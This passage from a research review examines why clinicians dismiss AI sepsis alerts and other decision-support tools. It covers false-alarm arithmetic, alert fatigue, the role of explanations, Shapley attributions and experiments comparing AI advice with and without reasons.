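Michigan's results for the new version show why. In the 2026 study, sepsis occurred in 4.1% of Michigan's encounters after the exclusions, and the model had a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 83% at the chosen threshold. Out of 10,000 patients, 410 would have or develop sepsis, and the model would flag 246 of them (60%). It would also wrongly flag about 1,630 (17%) of the 9,590 patients without sepsis.

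| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 246 | 1,630 | 1,876 |
| Not flagged | 164 | 7,960 | 8,124 |
| Total | 410 | 9,590 | 10,000 |

The PPV is 246 ÷ 1,876, or 13%. Staff must check between seven and eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

Raising the model's specificity would improve its PPV more than raising its sensitivity, because patients without sepsis outnumber those with it by more than 23 to 1. If the model caught all 410 cases but still raised 1,630 false flags, the PPV would rise only to 20%. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a PPV of 60% might be a reasonable balance between alert fatigue and better decisions. To reach that at 60% sensitivity, the model could wrongly flag only 164 of the 9,590 patients without sepsis, which would require a specificity of 98.3%.

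Prevalence has an equally strong effect. The next table keeps Michigan's sensitivity and specificity and changes only how common sepsis is.

| Patients with sepsis | True flags per 10,000 | False flags per 10,000 | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60 | 1,683 | 3% |
| 4.1% | 246 | 1,630 | 13% |
| 10% | 600 | 1,530 | 28% |
| 30% | 1,800 | 1,190 | 60% |

The same model would have a PPV of 60% in a unit where nearly a third of patients had sepsis. A hospital could reduce the share of false alarms by using the model only for patients at higher risk, although it would then miss cases among other patients. Other sepsis alerts have the same problem. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* reports that PPVs for sepsis alerts in emergency departments have ranged from 5.8% to 54%.

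This arithmetic also explains how a model can improve without staff noticing. In the 2021 study, the old version had a specificity of 83% and a PPV of 12% at Michigan. In the 2026 study, the new version had the same specificity and a far higher sensitivity at the same hospital, but its PPV was 13%. The comparison is rough because the two studies defined sepsis differently and covered different periods. But a nurse who judged the model by how often flagged patients turned out to have sepsis would have seen almost no change.

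### From flagged patients to repeated alerts

The figures so far count each patient once, but a patient whose score stays high can trigger repeated alerts. Wong and colleagues therefore also assessed each score separately, checking whether sepsis followed within a set time. A hospital would have to manage or silence 21 to 35 alerts for every true alert within 12 hours of sepsis, or 4 to 8 if sepsis at any later point in the stay counted.

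Tuttle and colleagues compared the two ways of counting on the same patients. Their patient-level analysis used the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis for patients who developed it, and the highest score in the entire stay for everyone else. This can overstate the model's accuracy, because it ignores false alarms earlier in the stays of sepsis patients. Their prediction-level analysis began two hours after admission. Every hour, they took the highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight.

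The AUROC was 0.86 at the patient level, with six false alerts for every true one, and 0.62 at the prediction level, with 24 false alerts for every true one. The patient-level ratio is closer to the experience of staff who see one flag per patient and then watch that patient for the rest of the stay, while the prediction-level ratio is closer for staff who must judge each new alert as it arrives, so neither describes every hospital.

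Hospitals often mute repeated alerts for several hours to reduce the burden. Wong and colleagues recommend this, having found that muting them for eight hours would substantially reduce the number of alerts, though it would not improve the PPV. However, Tuttle and colleagues found that an eight-hour mute lowered the AUROC to 0.53, barely above chance. They suggest that patients who later develop sepsis often trigger an early false alert, which then suppresses a later, well-timed alert.

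Their result may not apply to every installation, because they tested a general version of the model that Epic had not adjusted to local patients. With adjusted versions, Wong and colleagues obtained AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for individual scores over 12 hours, although they also used a different method. A hospital that mutes some alerts so that its nurses keep paying attention to the rest should at least check which alerts they no longer see.

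### Overload or distrust?

Researchers have proposed two main ways that many false alarms could lead clinicians to ignore an alert. The first is overload, in which clinicians receive more alerts than they have time or attention to sort, so they dismiss useful ones along with the rest. The second is learned distrust, in which clinicians find that a particular alert is usually wrong and stop responding to it, even when they have time.

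Alert overload and distrust call for different remedies. Removing any alert would help an overloaded nurse, even an accurate alert about another condition. A nurse who distrusts the sepsis alert needs that alert to become more accurate, and may need months of experience to notice the change. Overload should also ease on quiet shifts, while distrust should persist.

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, by Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), is one of the few direct tests of overload. They analysed about 1.27 million reminders and 326,000 drug warnings that 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York received between 2010 and 2013. They also tested a rival explanation, desensitisation, in which people respond less to an alert as it becomes familiar, whether or not it is accurate.

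With each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients or visits a clinician handled made no detectable difference. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time, although desensitisation would predict a decline.

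These results only partly fit overload. Clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit were more likely to accept reminders, whereas a general overload of alerts should make them less likely to. The study also compared clinicians without changing anyone's alerts, so differences between their practices or patients could account for some of the pattern. Ancker and colleagues could not judge whether each of more than a million alerts was correct, so they used repetition as a sign that an alert was uninformative. This measure could not isolate distrust, because a clinician might dismiss a repeated reminder if it was wrong the first time or if they had already dealt with it.

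Ancker and colleagues cite earlier studies with mixed results. A review of many alert systems found no relation between the number of alerts and the share overridden. In another study, responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, which looks more like desensitisation. A third found that the overall override rate fell after a hospital removed irrelevant alerts. This doesn't necessarily support the false-alarm account, because the rate could fall with no change in behaviour. If clinicians override all of 50 irrelevant alerts and half of 50 relevant ones, the override rate is 75%. Removing the irrelevant alerts brings it to 50%, even if clinicians treat the relevant ones as before.

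The evidence for distrust comes mostly from other kinds of alarm. Ancker and colleagues cite human factors experiments, which study how people work with equipment, in which people respond less once they learn that an alarm is unreliable. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviews hospital studies that link frequent, unspecific alerts to weaker responses, and some staff deliberately disabled the alarms. Like sepsis alerts, these monitors produce many false alarms about rare events, but they measure different things and interrupt staff in different ways.

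One interviewee in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said that the hospital's alerts were not effective, so staff did not rely on them and did not tire of them. This suggests that staff can distrust alerts without feeling fatigued by them. A questionnaire about fatigue would show no problem in such a hospital, even though its alerts had failed.

Researchers seldom measure alert fatigue. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that specified how to tell whether alert fatigue was present. That review used the number of alerts as a proxy, which assumes a link between alert numbers and fatigue that still needs testing. Only three of the 22 considered whether clinicians had been right to override an alert. Ray and colleagues propose looking for a sustained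 fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline, after accounting for other influences such as seasonal workload, but they note that this approach also needs testing.

### What nobody has measured about the Epic alerts

The accuracy figures for the Epic model are solid, but staff never saw many of its "alerts". Kamran and colleagues note that the 2021 Michigan study left out stays in which staff could have received a real alert. Its 6,971 flags were therefore hypothetical, and its conclusion that the model created a large burden of alert fatigue was an inference from their number. Tuttle and colleagues also ran the model silently. The count of alerts during the pandemic was based on one threshold and one daily limit for every hospital, regardless of each hospital's own settings.

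It is thus an inference, supported by interviews and by studies of other alerts, that false alarms lead clinicians to dismiss this model's alerts. There is even less support for the claim that false alarms lead clinicians to dismiss true alerts they would otherwise have acted on, which must happen for false alarms to harm patients through alert fatigue. None of the validation studies linked false alerts to a clinician's later response to a true one.

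The switch from the first version of the model to the second was an unusually good opportunity to test whether false alarms explain why clinicians ignore it. All four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied were already using alerts from the old version, and they changed nothing else about how they handled alerts when the new one replaced it. At equal sensitivity, the new version had a higher PPV at every site. The researchers reported the model's accuracy, but not how often clinicians responded to alerts before and after the switch.

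Hospitals that kept their alert logs could still make that comparison. If staff responded more often to the new model's alerts, perhaps gradually as they noticed the improvement, that would point to false alarms rather than opacity as the cause, because the new model is harder to understand than the old one. But the new model's correct alerts came earlier relative to doctors' own suspicions, which could also explain the rise. Researchers could partly address this by comparing only alerts for patients whom nobody had yet begun to test or treat.

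## Do clinicians say they dismiss AI because it does not explain itself?

Clinicians often say they want AI tools to explain their output. But when researchers ask clinicians why they dismiss a sepsis alert, they more often say that they already knew about the problem, disagreed with the alert or were busy. The best evidence that missing explanations matter comes from radiologists whose AI tools contradicted them, though one of their departments regularly used AI results that came with no explanation.

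### When the tool disagrees

If a radiologist judges a scan normal and a colleague judges it abnormal, the radiologist can ask why, and may learn that the colleague noticed a faint shadow or misread a rib. If an AI tool disagrees and gives no reason, the radiologist has much less information for deciding which judgement is right. *Critical Engagement* (2025), a philosophical paper, argues that developers should design medical AI so that practitioners can understand how it reached a recommendation. Practitioners could then decide whether to change their own judgement, and improve their practice in the process.

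That is an argument about how tools ought to work. If it also explains why clinicians abandon them, clinicians should discard unexplained results mainly when those results contradict their own view, because results they agree with need little explanation.

In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) observed how radiologists handled such disagreements, documenting more than 1,000 diagnoses over ten months in three departments of a large American teaching hospital. Each department used a neural network that had good published accuracy but provided no explanations for its results. The radiologists formed their own opinion before displaying the AI result, which differed from theirs in most of the cases observed.

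| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age in children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Detailed CT scans | Mammograms | One X-ray of the hand |
| AI output | Circles around suspected nodules | Shapes marking suspected areas | An age in years and months |
| Uncertainty before the AI result | High | High | Lower |
| Workload | High, with strong pressure to work quickly | Over 100 patients a day, under three minutes each | Seven or eight bone ages a day, among 40 to 50 other cases |
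| Response to the AI result | Regularly used it | Mostly ignored it | Rarely changed their opinion |

When the AI marked something chest radiologists had not expected, they zoomed in, scrolled through neighbouring slices, changed the contrast and looked up older scans. For one radiologist, the AI marked three areas he had not flagged, and he rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. When the AI results for another patient failed to load, a colleague set the case aside and phoned a technician to ask for them.

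When the tool marked something unexpected, breast radiologists usually looked at it briefly and dismissed it. They complained that it marked scars and stable calcium deposits they had already judged harmless. The paediatric radiologists' difficulty was that they matched each X-ray against a textbook with one standard image per year of age, while their tool reported ages such as 11 years and 8 months. When the tool disagreed with them, they looked again at the same X-ray and textbook, found nothing new and kept their first answer.

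Radiologists in all three departments complained that they could not tell why the tool had reached its result. One chest radiologist wanted to know how the tool distinguished a nodule from a spot that was not one. Radiologists made this complaint whether or not their department used its tool. Opacity alone cannot explain why only one of the three departments did, because none of the tools gave reasons for its results.

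Opacity may still have made every tool harder to use. The chest radiologists made up for the missing explanation by investigating for themselves, which was possible because a CT scan shows so much detail. A paediatric radiologist with a single X-ray had no comparable way to check whether the tool's extra eight months were right. If this reading is correct, explanations matter most when clinicians cannot check a result by other means. Urbanside could have tested this idea, because the bone-age algorithm's developers could produce maps of the areas that most influenced a result, but the hospital had not installed that feature.

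Time pressure is a plausible reason for the breast department's behaviour. A radiologist with less than three minutes per patient has little time to investigate several unexplained marks, and one said that evaluating them was not worth the time. Time pressure is a weaker explanation for the paediatric department, where radiologists read roughly half as many cases a day and took a second look. Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that it is one of three likely factors, along with the tool's ability to reduce the user's uncertainty and the richness of the other evidence available. Because the three departments differed in several of these ways at once, comparing them cannot isolate the effect of each factor.

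False alarms could also account for part of the difference. The tools' published accuracy was good, but the study did not measure how often each tool was right at Urbanside, and the hospital lacked the long-term follow-up needed to find out. In one case, a breast radiologist recalled a patient because of an area the tool had not marked, and a colleague who read the new images judged the area benign. The tool may have been right, but nobody could be sure without knowing what happened to the patient later.

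Lebovitz and colleagues conclude that explanations "may enable but not guarantee" that professionals use AI results, because professionals also need the time and willingness to make sense of them. They nevertheless urge developers to provide explanations. They reject the view of Urbanside's head of AI research that users would accept unexplained results from any tool that performed well.

### Reasons for dismissing a sepsis alert

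Sepsis alerts reach clinicians less conveniently than the AI results reached the Urbanside radiologists, who saw them just after making up their minds, on the screen where they were already working. A sepsis alert may appear while a nurse is helping another patient, and may concern something the doctor dealt with an hour ago.

Owoyemi and colleagues interviewed ten doctors and nurses in Chicago, who gave four reasons for dismissing Epic's alert: it conflicted with their own assessment, someone was already evaluating the patient for sepsis, it interrupted urgent care, or they did not belong to the patient's main team. They did not give a missing explanation as a reason, although they complained that the alert failed to make clear why it had appeared, which they described as a problem of usability and communication. The researchers sorted the answers with frameworks designed to study workflow,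 which may have made complaints about workflow more prominent.

Hijjawi and Ssentongo surveyed trainee doctors at Penn State about a sepsis alert and its companion treatment tool. The 67 who found either one unhelpful chose their reasons from a list. Their most common complaint was that alerts fired for patients who did not have sepsis or were already being treated, and 67.2% said the alerts were too frequent. The reported options did not include a lack of explanation, which would have been an odd complaint about an alert that displayed its criteria, so the survey can't show how much a missing explanation matters.

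The trainees proposed remedies that matched their complaints. The most popular was an alert that did not interrupt them (40.3%), followed by an option to record that the patient was already receiving treatment (34.3%). Nearly a third wanted the hospital to remove both tools, and 88% supported a plan to switch the alert off temporarily. Some of the irritation was avoidable, because 45% of the 80 trainees who knew the alert did not know how to suppress it, and the on-screen response options did not show which of them would do so.

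Results from two studies at the University of Pennsylvania's hospitals are more mixed. Ginestra, Giannini and Schweickert (2019), in *Clinician Perception of a Machine Learning-Based Early Warning System*, surveyed nurses and "providers", meaning doctors and the nurse practitioners and physician assistants who can also order treatment. Only 16% of providers and 42% of nurses found the alert helpful, and even fewer (9% and 30%) said it had changed the patient's care.

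This alert had done well in validation. *Clinician Perception of the Effectiveness of an Automated Early Warning System*, a conference abstract about the same system, gives a positive likelihood ratio of 13. The ratio is the sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity), and it indicates how much an alert raises the odds of the condition:

odds after an alert = odds before the alert × likelihood ratio.

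If 3.3% of patients had sepsis, as in the Boston study of the Epic model, an alert would raise the odds of sepsis from about 0.034 to 0.44, a probability of 31%. That would be better than most of the sepsis alerts described so far, but more than two in three alerts would still be false. The low ratings could therefore reflect a dislike of false alarms, or alerts that told providers what they already knew. The percentages measure how useful the alert seemed, not why providers rated it that way.

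Silvestri, Kmiec and colleagues (2022), in *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition*, interviewed 15 clinicians in the same health system about earlier alerts and a hypothetical new one. One nurse thought the hospital had dropped a previous sepsis alert because it went off too often and was not always accurate. A nurse practitioner or physician assistant said that, when confident in the treatment plan, they had clicked "no suspected sepsis" countless times to clear the screen and get on with something else.

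Some clinicians preferred to follow their own impression when an alert came without a clear explanation, and they wanted a new tool to show which variables had driven its prediction. They also asked for fewer false alarms, trends in vital signs, less interruption and a clear next step.

| Complaint | Chicago interviews | Pennsylvania interviews | Penn State survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, or contradicts the clinician | Reason for dismissal | Reason for dismissal | 74.6% |
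| Already known or treated | Reason for dismissal | Reason for dismissal | 68.7% |
| Wrong moment | Reason for dismissal | Reason for dismissal | 50.7% |
| No reason given | Complaint about usability | Reason to prefer one's own judgement | Not among the reported options |

No study has ranked all four complaints on equal terms, but a missing explanation is the one that clinicians cite least consistently as a reason for dismissal. A defender of the opacity account could reply that missing explanations contribute to some of the dismissals in the first row. A doctor who dismisses an alert because it contradicts their assessment might have reconsidered if the alert had pointed to a falling blood pressure, but would report the disagreement, not the missing explanation, as the reason.

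The reply is partly right, because it describes what happened with the bone-age tool at Urbanside. But it applies only when clinicians disagree with the tool. An explanation cannot make an alert informative to a doctor who has already ordered antibiotics, or less disruptive to a nurse handling an emergency. It may not help with many false alarms either. One Pennsylvania nurse complained about alerts set off by small changes in heart rate, which can happen when a patient gets out of bed for the first time in two weeks. An explanation that named heart rate would only have helped the nurse dismiss such an alert faster.

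### Reasons a nurse can pass on

Clinicians sometimes need an explanation so they can persuade a colleague. A nurse who receives a sepsis alert usually cannot order antibiotics and has to convince a doctor, who may be elsewhere in the hospital and may not have seen the patient. A high risk score alone is a weak argument if the doctor thinks the patient looks well.

In Chicago, one nurse told Owoyemi and colleagues that the unclear alert had made it harder to discuss a patient with doctors. Clinicians also could not reopen an alert after closing it, so a nurse who closed one before making a call could no longer check what it had shown. The hospital could ease that problem by letting staff reopen alerts, without making the model easier to understand. Nurses at Duke, who used a different model, had similar trouble on the telephone.

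A hospital can also give nurses authority through its procedures. A Pennsylvania nurse told Silvestri and colleagues that under an earlier alert, staff had to notify the charge nurse, and a member of the medical team had to come to the bedside at once and agree on a plan. The nurse therefore did not have to persuade the doctor that the model was right. Such rules add to the interruptions doctors face, however. At Penn State, a third of the trainees who were familiar with the alert said that nurses also contacted them about it, so doctors who had already dismissed the warning on their own screen could then hear about it again.

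The need to persuade doctors may help explain why nurses tend to like these alerts more than doctors do. In Chicago, four of the five nurses viewed the system favourably, compared with two of the five doctors, and the Pennsylvania survey found a similar difference. Another possible reason is that an alert is more likely to be news to a nurse than to the doctor already treating the patient for sepsis. Nurses may also have different expectations of the software.

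This use of explanations is easy to miss in an alert log, because a nurse who must respond to every alert will click on each one whether or not it comes with an explanation. The explanation's effect would appear later, in whether the nurse calls the doctor, how long the call takes and whether the doctor orders a test. A study that counted only clicks could conclude that explanations made no difference even if they had changed the nurse's conversation with the doctor.

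Giving one side of a conversation a persuasive document is also risky. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, 2026), a junior doctor interviewed in Australia expected such tools to become "bargaining chips" between clinical teams, because people trust written data more than a colleague's intuition. That would help a nurse who is right about a deteriorating patient, but it would also make a false alarm more likely to override a doctor's sound judgement.

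### What clinicians ask for

Studies that ask clinicians directly about explanations find much stronger support for them. *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI* (2025) reviewed 22 studies of what health professionals want from AI. The professionals were most interested in why a model produced a particular result, especially which features contributed and by how much. They also wanted to know how certain the result was, and some found it useful to see similar past cases. They were less interested in how developers prepared the data.

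The review cannot show whether explanations matter more than workflow, because it included only studies that dealt with explainability or how well a tool fits into clinical work. A study that found clinicians abandoned a tool only because of false alarms, for example, might not have qualified. Some of the evidence also comes from people who are not clinicians. The review repeatedly quotes Hong and colleagues (2020) to illustrate what health professionals want, but they interviewed people who build and use models in several industries, including software and social media.

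Two of the review's findings suggest limits to the demand for explanations. Some clinicians wanted to examine a tool's logic only when its result surprised them. In another reviewed study, clinicians were influenced by standard accuracy measures when deciding whether to take up a tool, but kept using it only if it was repeatedly right about their own patients. Explanations could therefore help a hospital introduce a tool but do little to keep clinicians using it.

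Rahman and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from interviews with 14 doctors and nurses in Australian intensive care. They showed the participants a prototype that predicted deterioration up to eight hours ahead and listed the three main factors behind each prediction. Two explanation methods listed different factors for the same patient, or ranked the same factor differently. Researchers call this known weakness of feature attribution the disagreement problem.

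The inconsistency did not trouble the participants much. Six said they trusted an accurate prediction more than an accurate explanation. One senior nurse would take a warning seriously even if its explanation was poor, then examine the patient to find the cause. Seven wanted explanations to be simple, concise and optional. Participants expected junior staff to need explanations more than senior staff, who could rely on experience.

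The researchers conclude that explanations are critical for establishing initial trust and matter less as users gain experience with a tool. But they interviewed each person only once, about a prototype, and none of the participants had used AI-driven decision support at work. Every prediction in the scenarios was also correct, so the interviews could not show how clinicians would react to a false alarm with a poor explanation, or whether a good explanation would help them recognise a false alarm. The idea that the need for explanations fades is reasonable but still needs testing with a deployed tool.

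The most favourable figures come from Baskerville, Willaime and colleagues (2026), in *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*. Ten British radiologists assessed how far lung cancer had spread, using scans that show both anatomy and the body's sugar uptake. For each of three patients, they recorded a cancer stage, saw an AI recommendation and then saw an explanation, and they could revise their answer after each step. The three explanations were a heatmap of influential areas, a plot of the broader concepts the model used, and a decision tree of its logic.

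The radiologists then rated how likely they would be to adopt each system, on a five-point scale where 3 meant as likely as a system without explanations. The median ratings were 5 for the heatmap, 4.5 for the concept plot and 4 for the decision tree. All ten rated the heatmap above 3, which would have had a probability of (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.001, if each radiologist had been equally likely to rate it above or below 3.

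But only one radiologist changed a stage after seeing an explanation, in about 30 readings. The explanations could still be useful, because a radiologist whose first answer was right should not change it, and an explanation can help by showing why the AI is wrong. Still, stated willingness to adopt a tool rose greatly with almost no visible change in decisions. Researchers have used larger, better-designed experiments to test whether explanations have more effect.

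There are reasons to discount the ratings. A consultant radiologist, not an AI, supplied the recommendations and explanations, so the explanations were clearer and more faithful than those that software produces for a real model. The initials of the ten participants match those of ten of the paper's co-authors, who presumably had a stake in the project. The researchers tested whether the explanations were useful by comparing the ratings with 1, the lowest point on the scale. No rating can fall below 1, so that test could not have counted against the explanations.

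When an explanation exposed a flaw in the AI's reasoning, interview participants often blamed the explanation and rated it poorly, even though explanations are meant to expose such flaws. A developer who chose explanations based on user ratings might therefore reject the ones that best revealed errors.

In most of these studies, people gave their opinion on the idea of an explanation. This can overstate demand, because few clinicians would say that they preferred to know less, and asking for an explanation in an interview takes none of the time that reading one on a busy ward would. Studies can also understate demand, since the Penn State doctors could not choose an option that their questionnaire did not offer. The Chicago interviews covered actual dismissals of an installed tool, which makes them more relevant to abandonment than any study of a prototype, but they relied on ten people's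 recollections.

Lebovitz and colleagues avoided much of this problem by observing the work. Radiologists in all three departments at Urbanside opened the AI results, so a survey might have counted them all as users, and in interviews all three groups might have called for explanations. Only by watching them work did the researchers learn that one group was changing its diagnoses because of the tool and the other two mostly were not.

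### What the law requires

American and European laws also promote transparency in decision support, mainly to prevent clinicians from relying on software uncritically. The 21st Century Cures Act, an American law of 2016, exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on the software. This gives developers a commercial reason to show how the software reaches its recommendations, but they can instead keep the model opaque and seek approval for it as a device. Software that analyses medical images is excluded from the exemption however well its results are explained, so tools like those at Urbanside would not qualify. The separate American requirement for model cards, which the federal government has proposed to drop, does not oblige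 developers to give a reason with each alert either.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classifies AI in many medical devices as high-risk. Baskerville and colleagues note that the Act requires human oversight of such systems and allows users to disregard, override or reverse their output. They present explanations as a way to meet this requirement, but clinicians can override a result without understanding it, as the breast radiologists at Urbanside did every day. The Act's transparency provisions go further, requiring developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. But the Act does not require an explanation with every result, and developers must describe a system's explanatory features only "where applicable".

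The Act requires human oversight in order to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and it warns specifically against trusting automated output too much. Abandoning a tool is the opposite problem. A doctor who overrides most alerts after considering them is exercising the oversight the Act calls for, even if the hospital's managers regard the tool as a failure. As passed, the Act applies these duties to AI in medical devices only from August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them by a year.

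## Do explanations change what clinicians decide?

Explanations have usually had little or no detectable effect on clinicians' decisions when researchers compared the same AI advice with and without reasons, even where clinicians rated the explained version more highly. A few experiments found that reasons made decisions more accurate, while others found that they did not stop clinicians from following bad advice. Almost all of this evidence comes from written cases and stored images that participants studied because a researcher asked them to.

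### How software divides a risk score among its inputs

The most common kind of explanation is feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the prediction. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which people, mostly clinicians, evaluated explanations, and 37 of those studies used attribution. On a scan, the inputs are small areas of the picture, and the shares appear as a heatmap. For a sepsis score, the inputs are measurements such as heart rate and lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood of very sick patients, and the shares usually appear as a list or bar chart.

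One widely used method calculates Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. The software starts with the risk the model would predict for a patient about whom it knew nothing. It then adds the patient's measurements one at a time and records how much each addition changes the predicted risk. An input's effect can depend on which others the model already has, so the software averages over every possible order. For input i,

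share of i = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ].

n is the number of inputs, S is a set of inputs that leaves out i, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and f(S) is the risk the model predicts from S alone. The sum covers every such S. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

Suppose a model has only two inputs, lactate and heart rate, and starts from a baseline risk of 4%. It predicts a risk of 10% given the patient's lactate alone, 6% given the heart rate alone, and 16% given both.

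| Order | Lactate adds | Heart rate adds |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate first | 6 points (4% to 10%) | 6 points (10% to 16%) |
| Heart rate first | 10 points (6% to 16%) | 2 points (4% to 6%) |
| Average | 8 points | 4 points |

A nurse might see "lactate +8, heart rate +4" beside a patient's score of 16%. These shares add up to 12 points, the difference between the score and the 4% baseline.

That display doesn't show how much of the risk comes from the two measurements in combination. Lactate alone raises the risk by 6 points and heart rate alone by 2, but together they raise it by 12. The Shapley method splits the extra 4 points equally between them. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) used an extension of the method that lists combinations separately. In this example it would give 6 points to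 lactate, 2 to heart rate and 4 to the pair. This is more informative, but a model with 66 inputs, like the current Epic sepsis model, has 2,145 possible pairs. It also has more than 70 quintillion possible sets of inputs, so software estimates the shares from a sample of them.

### What the shares do not show

A share of 8 points for lactate means that the lactate result raised the model's predicted risk. It doesn't mean that lactate is causing the patient's illness, or that lowering it would make the patient safer. A drug that slowed the heart might lower the score in the example without treating the infection. *To explain or not to explain?* warns that clinicians may wrongly infer causes from explanations based on correlations, some of them accidental. In the first Epic sepsis model, for example, an attribution could have shown antibiotics raising the risk of sepsis, when a doctor had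 ordered them only because they already suspected it.

The shares also depend on the baseline, which is the value someone chooses to stand in for the patient's own lactate result. For a related attribution method, *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) used the median values of 100 randomly chosen past cases. If a developer took the baseline from intensive care, where many patients have high lactate, the same result would receive a smaller share, even though the patient and the score had not changed.

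A clinician also cannot tell from the shares whether the prediction is correct, because they add up to the score whether or not the patient has sepsis. Even a medically sensible explanation can mislead. Three specialists reviewed the explanations that He and colleagues' software produced, and engineers then added rules to bring them into line with medical knowledge. Experts judged 52.5% of the items right in every respect before the change and 74.3% after it. But the rules changed only the explanations, not the model that calculates the insulin dose. If that model relied on a medically absurd pattern, the improved explanation could hide it.

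### Liking, trust, agreement and correct decisions

Experiments on explanations measure at least four outcomes, and a gain in one need not bring a gain in the others.

- Liking is how useful or satisfying clinicians say an explanation is.
- Trust is their stated belief that the tool will help them.
- Agreement is how far their decisions follow the tool's advice, whatever they say about it.
- Correctness is how well their decisions match the true diagnosis or an expert reference.

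When the advice is a number, researchers often measure agreement as weight on advice:

weight on advice = (first answer − final answer) ÷ (first answer − advice).

Weight on advice measures how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the advice. If a doctor first gives a patient a 40% chance of survival, sees a computer estimate of 70% and moves to 50%, the weight is one third. It is 0 if the doctor ignores the advice and 1 if the doctor adopts it completely, whether or not the advice was good.

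Many studies measure only whether clinicians like and trust explanations. Brown and colleagues showed 39 nurses and doctors three kinds of explanation for a model that predicts deterioration in hospital patients. Participants liked feature attributions best and said that all three kinds increased their trust and understanding. After each explanation, they slightly changed their ranking of the patient's most important measurements. However, the researchers told participants that every patient was at high risk, and did not test whether the explanations improved decisions.

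### The same advice with and without reasons

*The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems* (Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues, 2023) reports a study at the Medical University of Vienna in which 32 anaesthesia and intensive care doctors read the charts of 59 critically ill patients and estimated each patient's chance of survival. For each patient, each doctor then saw an estimate from one of two supposed AI systems, chosen at random, and could revise their own. Both systems gave the same estimate for a given patient, but only one showed the factors behind it.

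The median weight on advice was 0.35 without explanations and 0.31 with them, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.115). When the researchers asked the doctors months later how much they had trusted each system, those who remembered gave the explained system a median of 7 out of 10 and the unexplained one 4, even though the explained system had not influenced them more.

Because the reasons in this experiment were partly fictional and their values were random, the result provides little evidence about whether a good explanation would change decisions. The trust ratings are more informative, because they suggest that uninformative reasons can increase trust in a tool.

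*Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (Wysocki, Davies and colleagues, 2023) tested CORONET, a real tool that advises whether to admit cancer patients who have Covid-19. Twenty-three health professionals assessed five invented patients using only the tool's score, then five others using the score, a plot of past patients and a chart of feature attributions. Beforehand, 20 of the 23 had said they wanted to know which features contributed to a recommendation. But adding the plot and chart did not significantly change their satisfaction or trust. About a quarter found the tool more helpful for making safe decisions with these explanations, and about a quarter found it less helpful.

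Each set included one patient whom the tool wrongly advised sending home. Fifteen of the 23 participants followed that advice without an explanation, and 11 did so with one. The explanation may have helped, but the two patients had different conditions, so the error may have been easier to spot in the second. Participants who agreed with the tool also decided faster with an explanation, in a median of 38 seconds instead of 48. The explanation may have reassured them, or they may have sped up with practice, since the explained cases always came last.

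Two other experiments also measured correctness, and both had clinicians judge the same cases at every stage. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Their average error was 23.5 days without the model, 15.7 days with its estimate, and 14.3 days with both its estimate and an explanation. The explanation compared parts of the image with similar images from the model's training data.

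In a study by He and colleagues, eight doctors chose insulin doses for 40 patients. Their doses differed from those an expert panel recommended by an average of 1.14 units when they worked alone, 1.01 when they saw the AI's dose, and 0.89 when they also saw an explanation for it.

In the table, figures run from advice alone to advice with reasons.

| | Laxar and colleagues | Wysocki and colleagues | Nicolson and colleagues | He and colleagues |
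|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 32 doctors | 23 professionals | 10 clinicians | 8 doctors |
| Liking | Not compared | No significant change | Divided opinions | Not reported |
| Trust | 4 to 7 out of 10, recalled later | No significant change | 3.3 to 3.0 out of 5, not significant | Not reported |
| Agreement | Weight on advice 0.35 to 0.31, not significant | Different patients, so not comparable | Weight on advice 0.65 to 0.71, not significant | Not reported |
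| Correctness | Not measured | Different patients, so not comparable | Error 15.7 to 14.3 days, not significant | Error 1.01 to 0.89 units, not significant |

An experiment with eight or ten participants can easily miss a real effect. In the insulin study, seeing the AI's dose reduced the error by 0.13 units, and seeing the explanation reduced it by another 0.12. Neither reduction was statistically significant alone, but the combined reduction was. Explanations may have helped, particularly the less experienced doctors, who accounted for most of the improvement. But the doctors always saw the explanation last, when they were judging the same patients for the third time, so repetition may also have contributed.

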